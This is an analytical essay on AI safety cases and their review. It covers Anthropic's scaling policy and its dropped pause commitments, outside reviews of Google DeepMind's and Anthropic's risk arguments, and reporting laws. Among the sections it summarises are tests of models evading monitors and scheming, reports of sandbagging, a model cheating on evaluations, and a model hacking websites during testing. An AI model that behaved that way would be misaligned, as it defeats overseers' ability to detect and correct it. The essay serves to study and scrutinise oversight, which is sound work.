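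The timing of approval is also loose. The board and the trust approve a report that comes out every three to six months, and Anthropic does not state that they must do so before the model's release. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, so Mowshowitz slightly overstates the problem in complaining that the policy has no check before deployment. But the officer's approval is a much weaker check than a vote by the board and the trust.

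### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment until it has one. The commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
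- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments. It will match or exceed their overall protection, as best it can judge, and delay until it does.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that the measure is a significant improvement on its own and that it could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay.

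Mowshowitz points out that the appendix leaves out the most likely situation, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. The invented example describes this situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it has not promised to. Since version 3.1, the policy has made clear that the company remains free to pause in such cases.

The two commitments to delay are also limited to "highly capable" models, a term that here includes only models past the threshold for automated research. The hypothetical version 2, which is dangerous because of its biological capabilities, would not qualify even if its developer had no rivals.

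That threshold is high because AI has to double the pace of progress, producing two years' worth in one. In Anthropic's illustration, if models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. Version 3.4 adds that the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown with other causes. Models would also cross the threshold if they could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost.

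Williams and Freund also notice that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and adds more if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. This matters when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to be common. A lack of information used to be a reason to keep the stricter standard, but version 3 requires clear or strong evidence before that standard applies, so the company is free to go ahead when it lacks information.

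### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's reasoning starts from two claims few people would dispute: that the total risk of a catastrophe depends on every developer, and that society should care more about that total than about any one company's share.

Anthropic's argument depends mainly on what would happen if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them. It argues that the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for, so it will not promise in advance to pause alone.

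Whether that claim holds depends on the size of two effects. A pause removes the danger from the careful company's own new models, but it adds whatever danger comes from the company falling behind. The policy gives no estimate of either. The second effect must depend on how long the pause lasts, since a developer that stops for two months can keep its researchers and go on selling its existing models. A pause might also influence others. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred action on the collective problem. Lifland (2026) similarly argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that pausing AI research soon would buy time and signal seriousness to China before negotiations on an international slowdown.

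Even if all of Anthropic's claims are true, they seem to justify an exception for when competitors are reckless, and the old policy already had one. Williams and Freund consider this option, but they think a company that had to invoke the exception to release a model would be tempted to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer that Anthropic drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks.

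They also report a second justification from Anthropic, that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, sees an advantage in a Risk Report that cannot block a release, because its writers have less reason to misrepresent the risks. This is a serious problem for safety cases generally. Making a release depend on the case puts its writers under pressure to make it succeed. Removing that condition lets them be candid, but it also lets the company release the model whatever they conclude.

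### The dispute over the dropped promise

Mowshowitz says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The footnote only partly weakens that charge. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards, but only if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protection. By its own account, the situation it feared had not arisen when it removed the general promise.

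His other main criticism is that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges that argument itself, when a company can always write a case that convinces itself if the release matters enough. Anthropic partly agrees. It acknowledges in the policy that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and says it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's argument is adequate. Until they do, version 3 leaves the decision to Anthropic's leaders.

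Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI but not on its behalf, were rather negative at first and became more positive, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and they had never thought it likely to pause. That is a sensible way to judge the practical effect, but it is not much of a defence of the original promise. Both authors still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

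The argument became much more public in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cite the loss of the unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. It is striking that people with such different views signed the same statement, though they need not agree that a pause would have been wise. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced publicly. Karnofsky himself called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest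 change in version 3.

Anthropic can also point to times when it has held back. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts that chief executive Dario Amodei answered an earlier critic by listing costly choices, including delaying the model Mythos and filtering biology questions very strictly. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations sometimes forced the company to make these choices.

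Less than two weeks after the statement, Amodei announced another delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, to January. Staff will use the time to work on security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise. But Amodei said that no particular safety or security risk had prompted the training delay, so we can't infer from it what Anthropic would do after a failed safety case.

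In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to recognise when it has reached that point, or to stop then.

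## Who checks a safety case and what the checks have found

The company that wants to release an AI model usually also decides whether the argument for its safety is good enough. Boards, the public, courts and licensing bodies can rely on that argument only if somebody competent has tried to find flaws in it. Outsiders have published a few detailed reviews. They found serious gaps in Google DeepMind's reasoning and in Anthropic's, although the reviewers of Anthropic's reports still accepted the company's main conclusions.

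### What a reviewer does

A reviewer can start with the logic, by asking whether the conclusion could be false even if every claim were true. In the invented case for version 2, all four claims could be true and a novice could still learn to make a weapon by asking questions that each look harmless, so the case needs another claim.

The reviewer also looks for defeaters, the engineers' term for facts that would undermine a claim. For example, if the hired red team wrote all its attacks in English, the developer has given no reason to believe that the filters work just as well in Korean, though they might.

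Buhl and colleagues recommend checking selected pieces of evidence directly, for instance by rerunning some of the developer's tests. This can expose mistakes and selective reporting, but not whether a test measures the wrong thing, so the reviewer has to consider that separately.

The reviewer also needs to check the scope. The invented case covers version 2 as released. It does not cover any use by contractors of a copy with the filters switched off, and someone who reads only the conclusion may not notice. Buhl and colleagues say the reviewer should also question the objective if the developer chose it.

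### Google DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The case argues that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm in this way. It is an inability argument, so it does not depend on whether the model has such goals. In outline:

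- Conclusion: the model, as the company uses it internally, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.
  - What harm would require: a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. Evidence: earlier research, and a comparison with human employees.
  - What the model lacks: Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both abilities. Evidence: five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

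The comparison with employees assumes that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies. If a company watches its models at least as closely, a model would need similar skill to get away with anything serious.

In one stealth test, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that an automated monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. In a test of manipulation, however, current models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to realise that it could not finish a job without changing a configuration file. Current models did not do this reliably.

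Google DeepMind described its pass marks as somewhat arbitrary and warned that it had few human results for comparison. It also acknowledged that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

### What the outside reviewers found

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues tried to find flaws in this argument and described the attempt in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

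The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases under which no credible doubt that could change the conclusion should remain. They first read the case separately so that they would not influence one another. They then mapped the system, worked out for themselves how it could lead to severe harm, and challenged each step of the argument. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion.

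The reviewers found serious problems with the claim about what harm would require. They looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight, and offered two main examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past the normal checks without anyone needing to hide it.

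CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss fell short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need. But CrowdStrike alone refutes the general claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, a claim that Google DeepMind had supported with little more than an analogy.

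The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. A model without stealth would fail a long test of covert rule-breaking, but so would a stealthy model that was bad at planning, so failure is weak evidence about stealth. By this standard, only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, and the eleven awareness tests amounted to about three distinct ones. The results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

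One reason for that gap is that the tests mainly examined the model by itself. In use, other software gives a model instructions, memory and tools, and people review some of what it does. The reviewers' map of the system has eleven components, and the tests examined one of them. A model that could not work out how the company monitors it might find the answer in its instructions or stored notes.

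The safety case's scope was also unclear. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or say whether "internal use" meant use by its own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run services with billions of users.

The reviewers lacked much of the information they needed to settle these points. They had no description of the full system, no record of the hazards Google DeepMind had considered, no numerical risk targets and no account of how oversight worked in practice, and they spent much of their time reconstructing this material. The company clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but there was little other contact. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

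Some of the reviewers' criticism is harsh for a research paper, because they judged the case by the standard for release decisions although they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one. Several objections concern its departures from Assurance 2.0, a format for safety cases that one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They showed that the argument had not ruled out scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not show that the model was capable of it.

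The full method may not always be necessary. The reviewers noticed many of the problems when they first read the case, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. A few experienced people could probably find a good share of the faults in days, which would help when a company is waiting to release a model.

### How small doubts add up

A safety case can fail even when each of its claims seems well supported. Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the four claims for version 2, and that errors in them are independent. The chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. With 20 claims it would be 36 per cent. If errors tend to occur together, the figure for four claims is higher, but it cannot exceed 95 per cent.

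A false claim does not make a disaster certain. To turn doubt about the argument into an estimate of risk, the reviewer also has to ask how dangerous the model would be if the argument failed:

Yearly risk = (chance the argument is right × risk if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the argument, if right, puts version 2's yearly risk exactly at its limit of 1 in 10,000,000. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case the safeguards stop only nine in ten attempts and the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000. The chance of error then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the yearly risk, which is a hundred times the limit.

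| Chance that the argument is wrong | Total yearly risk | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | About 1 in 5,300 | About 1,900 times |
| 1% | About 1 in 100,000 | About 100 times |
| 0.01% | About 1 in 5,000,000 | Twice |

No reviewer could honestly claim to be 99.99 per cent sure of an argument about such a new kind of system. Barrett and colleagues write that engineers typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can show this just by testing a system's behaviour from outside.

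The developer may therefore gain more by limiting the damage if the safety argument is wrong than by refining the argument. If a narrower release cut the risk when the argument is wrong from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, a 1 per cent chance of error would add only 1 in 10,000,000 to the overall risk.

A second line of argument can also help, provided that the same mistake would not undermine both. Google DeepMind's case seems to have this protection, because it holds if the model lacks either of the two abilities. If the company could be 95 per cent sure that each was missing, and the errors were independent, the chance of being wrong about both would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But the errors may not be independent, because a model that deliberately underperformed could fail both sets of tests. And if severe harm doesn't require both abilities, showing that one is missing is not enough.

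### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has given its reviewers far more information. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages withheld from the public, along with a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak.

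METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. A model's behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test, and METR wanted Anthropic to investigate this effect. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not tested the two models in the same way. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of what the model could do unaided was a survey of 16 employees.

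The same survey was central to a second argument. Anthropic reasoned that because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey could not support that conclusion.

Anthropic asked its staff whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace such a researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

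Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, because the key table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

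METR also found a flaw in the logic. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research, it would not have replaced the researchers, but it could speed up progress enough to create the dangers Anthropic was trying to rule out.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, no credible reports had emerged of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR (2026) had also said in the March review that it would have been less confident if there had not been several weeks of public use without a major incident.

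Public experience is good evidence about a model already in use, but a company does not have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's argument about automated research probably reached the right conclusion, but it failed as a safety case under the rule that a system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

The reviews led Anthropic to improve its sabotage report, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. But reviewers who start from a developer's account of its risks may miss a danger that the developer has overlooked. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic later admitted that its February report had left out the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. The company raised its rating of what the risk had been in February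 from very low to low. METR had not reviewed that report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how harm could occur and compare their list with the developer's, which gives them a better chance of noticing such a gap.

### One-sided reasoning and paperwork

Anthropic's survey illustrates an old objection to safety cases. A team that has to argue that a system is safe tends to look for reasons why it is, and may question unwelcome answers harder than welcome ones. Buhl and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on this confirmation bias and on the false assurance that a weak case can give. British investigators found similar problems after a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006.

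One response is to have someone else argue against the developer's case. Leveson herself recommends trying to show that a system is unsafe, and Barrett's team followed her advice. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed a more formal version, in which reviewers consider a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that paying someone to argue against an AI system's safety would be useless. METR did much the same job when it found the faults in the survey.

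According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more general objection: he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason less well, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and they connect his complaint with their own warning about "paper safety".

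They concede a lot with this reply, since they say themselves that few AI safety cases work that way. A better reply is that evidence still needs interpreting. A larger and more neutral survey would not have shown that AI could dangerously speed up research without replacing every researcher. METR could challenge Anthropic's reasoning on this point because Anthropic had written it down.

A company under pressure to release a model can still bias a written safety case by choosing which evidence to gather and when to stop looking. Greenblatt's advice would be most useful before anyone drafts the case, because the staff who design the tests do not yet have a conclusion to defend.

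### Independence, pay and access

Buhl and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing reviewers. An internal safety team knows the models well but works for the company, while an outside ethics board is more independent but has less time and practical experience. The published reviews show a similar trade-off among outside reviewers.

| | Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro | METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | METR on automated research |
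|---|---|---|---|
| Time from start to publication | At least three months | One month | Two months |
| Private information | Almost none | Full report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results |
| Developer's influence on the review | Could comment on a draft | Could redact or veto it | Could redact or veto it |
| Conclusion | Important gaps in the case | Risk very low, but several claims weak | Risk very low, but evidence inadequate |

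Anthropic could veto METR's reviews, and METR agreed to keep Anthropic's information confidential. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review, and Anthropic removed nothing from the other review. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people might have noticed if one had never appeared. A veto can still make a reviewer more cautious, and METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions.

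Anthropic's current scaling policy gives reviewers more freedom. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. The company may redact the risk report it gives them only where the law or its own legal rights require it.

The policy also has rules on conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

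The rule on pay is looser. Reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. A firm that earned 90 per cent of its income from AI developers could meet that condition and still have a strong reason not to upset them.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusion. Neither of METR's 2026 reviews was required under that rule. The trust can also request a review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and urges it to do so next time.

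Even a compulsory review may come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, normally after executives have approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later.

Outside checks may soon become more common. The Cato Institute's paper on the voluntary commitments that leading developers and the White House announced in autumn 2026 discusses having outside auditors test whether a company's risk controls are sound. Who pays the auditors and what they are allowed to see will matter a great deal, especially if their approval ever brings legal protection.

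An audit of controls is narrower than a review of a safety case. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran its staff survey as planned without asking whether a survey of 16 people could support the conclusion. Anthropic's policy already provides for such an audit, a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures.

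## Safety cases as the basis of public reports

Reviewers can spend months on a developer's evidence, but most people see only what the developer publishes. This is usually a system card full of test scores, and readers from outside the field can rarely tell which scores matter. A developer that has written a safety case has already had to work out which scores matter and why, so it can publish that explanation along with the scores.

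### From a test score to a claim

Suppose the invented developer's system card for version 2 includes the line "Our safeguards blocked 99 per cent of harmful biology requests in red-team testing." If each such request has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 requests has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer. The danger depends on how many answers a weapon requires and how long people keep trying, which the line doesn't cover.

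In a safety case, the developer could turn the same result into a claim, again with invented figures:

- Claim: getting enough help from version 2 to make a weapon takes longer than 99 in 100 novices would keep trying.
- Evidence: the red team made 2,000 harmful requests over 1,200 hours and got 20 answers, or one every 60 hours. Specialists estimate that a novice would need at least 15 such answers, which would take 900 hours. Experts surveyed by the developer think only 1 novice in 100 would go on for more than 300.
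- Assumptions: novices are no better at this than the red team, and each answer takes fresh effort.
- Scope: requests in English through the developer's own service, with the filters in use on 1 November 2026, for six months.
- Condition for withdrawal: later tests bring the average below 20 hours an answer, or somebody finds a single method that gets most harmful requests answered.

The 20-hour figure follows from the evidence, because 15 answers at 20 hours each take 300 hours. The other condition is needed because the argument assumes that each answer takes fresh effort. If a novice spends 60 hours finding a jailbreak that works on everything, the other 14 answers may take minutes, and the total would fall from 900 hours to little more than 60. An outsider who discovers such a jailbreak can see from the published claim that it defeats the argument.

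The rewritten version also rightly makes the result look less impressive, because it lets readers work out how much the other safeguards must still do, which they couldn't do from the line in the system card. The developer's limit requires its safeguards to defeat all but 1 in 100,000 attempts, so if the filters leave 1 novice in 100 still trying, the other measures must stop 999 out of every 1,000 of those who persist.

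Tests of a model's goals depend even more on unstated assumptions. A developer's report that it found no dangerous goals is reassuring only if its tests would have found such goals had they existed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this assumption a reliability claim. Anthropic relied on one when it concluded that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk. Redwood argues that current evidence gives such claims little support. That evidence includes auditing games, in which researchers plant bad behaviour in a model to see whether others can find it. A safety case has to give evidence that the tests are reliable, whereas a system card can assume this with little comment.

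### What the law requires

Three American states now require public reports on frontier models. California acted first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require independent yearly audits of large AI developers.

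The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply through a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter agree to write a model report.

| | What the largest developers must report | Who receives it | Maximum penalty for false statements | Position in December 2026 |
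|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments and their results | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
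| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | The same, in machine-readable form | The public; state officials also receive audit reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU, model report | Reasoned justification that the risk is acceptable | The EU's AI Office; the public may receive a summary | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In use; the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |

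AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets two levels of reporting. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish basic facts that don't concern danger, such as the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and describe the other steps it took under its own safety framework. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

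California requires developers to summarise their assessments, but not to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could report that version 2 of its model crossed the threshold for biological weapons, list the filters it added and comply without explaining why those filters are sufficient.

The invented developer would also have to widen its safety case to match the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The safety case for version 2 counts only events that kill at least 1,000 people, so it leaves out an attack that kills 200.

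California is stricter than Anthropic and Google about comparisons with rivals. The definition excludes harm from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook, but the other source cannot be a general-purpose AI model, so a competitor's chatbot does not count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, including the contents of the report. New York requires the safety framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles risk, whereas California requires only a description of the developer's approach. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or deploys a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but the Act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts as the statement's contents, and nothing about safety.

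Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four subjects for large developers' reports in Illinois. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that only Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which could make companies easier to compare. The auditors will check compliance and internal controls, which is a narrower task than reviewing a safety case. Developers will have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

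The EU's model report comes closest to a safety case. The developer must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions play the same role as the condition for withdrawal in the rewritten claim above. However, the developer sets the standard of acceptability in its own framework. It sends the report to the AI Office and has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may not see the reasoning. The reports required by the American states are public but don't have to include this reasoning.

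### False statements and broken promises

All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and New York exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar exception in Illinois. In California and New York, the prohibition covers every frontier developer, but only large ones can be fined for breaking it.

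A published safety case contains many more statements about risk than a list of test scores, and people who later sue the developer over harm may quote them. But a careful case, written beforehand, is also good evidence that the developer had reasonable grounds for what it published. A cautious lawyer might still advise the developer to publish the scores without the argument.

The American fines are too small to change that calculation much. California legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. A developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover would risk a $1 million fine for a first false statement in New York. In Europe, the same company could be fined up to $300 million for misleading the Commission in response to a formal request for information.

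California and New York can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. In principle, if a company's framework requires a safety case at a certain threshold and the company releases the model without one, the state attorney general can go to court. But a company can choose what to put in the framework it publishes to comply with these laws. OpenAI has a separate document for legal requirements, and Anthropic states in its scaling policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A promise to write safety cases may be harder to enforce if it appears only in the voluntary policy.

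### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than the state laws require. Its Risk Reports cover the company's activities as a whole, including some models it uses only internally. For each main danger, Anthropic must describe the evidence and its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first of the series, focused on Claude Opus 4.6. The company rated both the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk of their helping with known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risk for new kinds of weapon "low", with substantial uncertainty.

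The section on sabotage is effectively a safety case, though it is not called one. Anthropic argues that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that its tests found none in Opus 4.6 and that the model could not have undermined those tests. It adds that the model has limited ability to reason without revealing its thoughts or to carry out long projects. It then lists eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and explains why it thinks each is unlikely.

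The other sections are much shorter than the one on sabotage, which runs to about 45 pages. The section on automated research is five pages long, and METR later found its evidence inadequate, although METR accepted its conclusion.

For each danger, Anthropic assesses both the marginal risk of its own systems and what it calls the absolute risk, the level the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. The absolute measure is useful because it stops a company from making its own risk look small by pointing to everyone else's.

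Anthropic reaches its overall judgement in less than a page. It argues that its work does society more good than harm because the risks are low and because continuing to build and release models lets it do useful things, such as safety research and informing the public. Someone could accept all four ratings and still reject this conclusion, for instance because they doubt that the world gains much from having Anthropic at the frontier. The ratings are also words rather than probabilities, so they are hard to weigh against any benefit.

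### The August report and its weakest link

The next report, published on 14 August 2026, has 186 pages and covers the period up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's explanation, describes three main dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Only the argument about misalignment is set out formally.

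That argument divides misalignment into what Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. The risk from each is a product:

Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The formula is more useful for showing how the claims depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to reason or act harmfully without detection. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

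Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has widespread unknown misalignment, and that safeguards would fail to prevent 10 per cent of the harm. The expected harm is the product of the two, or 0.1 per cent of the full harm. If the model could hide its reasoning, tests would be less likely to have found the misalignment and monitoring would be less likely to stop the harm. The two figures might then be 10 per cent and 80 per cent, making the expected harm 8 per cent of the full harm, or 80 times as much.

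Now suppose Anthropic is 95 per cent sure that its models lack this ability. The combined figure is (0.95 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 8), or about 0.5 per cent. Most of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the first claim is wrong. A reader with limited time should therefore check the evidence for that claim first.

Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he doubts some of the evidence. Much of it comes from tests in which models were bad at hiding their reasoning or actions, and a model that recognised the tests might have done badly on purpose. He also disputes Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. The company again considered eight routes to catastrophe, and ruling those out is little evidence against one that nobody thought of.

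His most damaging criticism is of the monitoring that Anthropic relies on to catch misbehaviour. He says a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic's claims alone implied a very low risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents to explain the higher rating.

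Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production systems. The company thought AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

The August report also revealed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Mowshowitz notes that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. If Anthropic had published only what California's law requires, the public might never have heard of Model 2. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential. An earlier draft of the bill would have made such assessments public.

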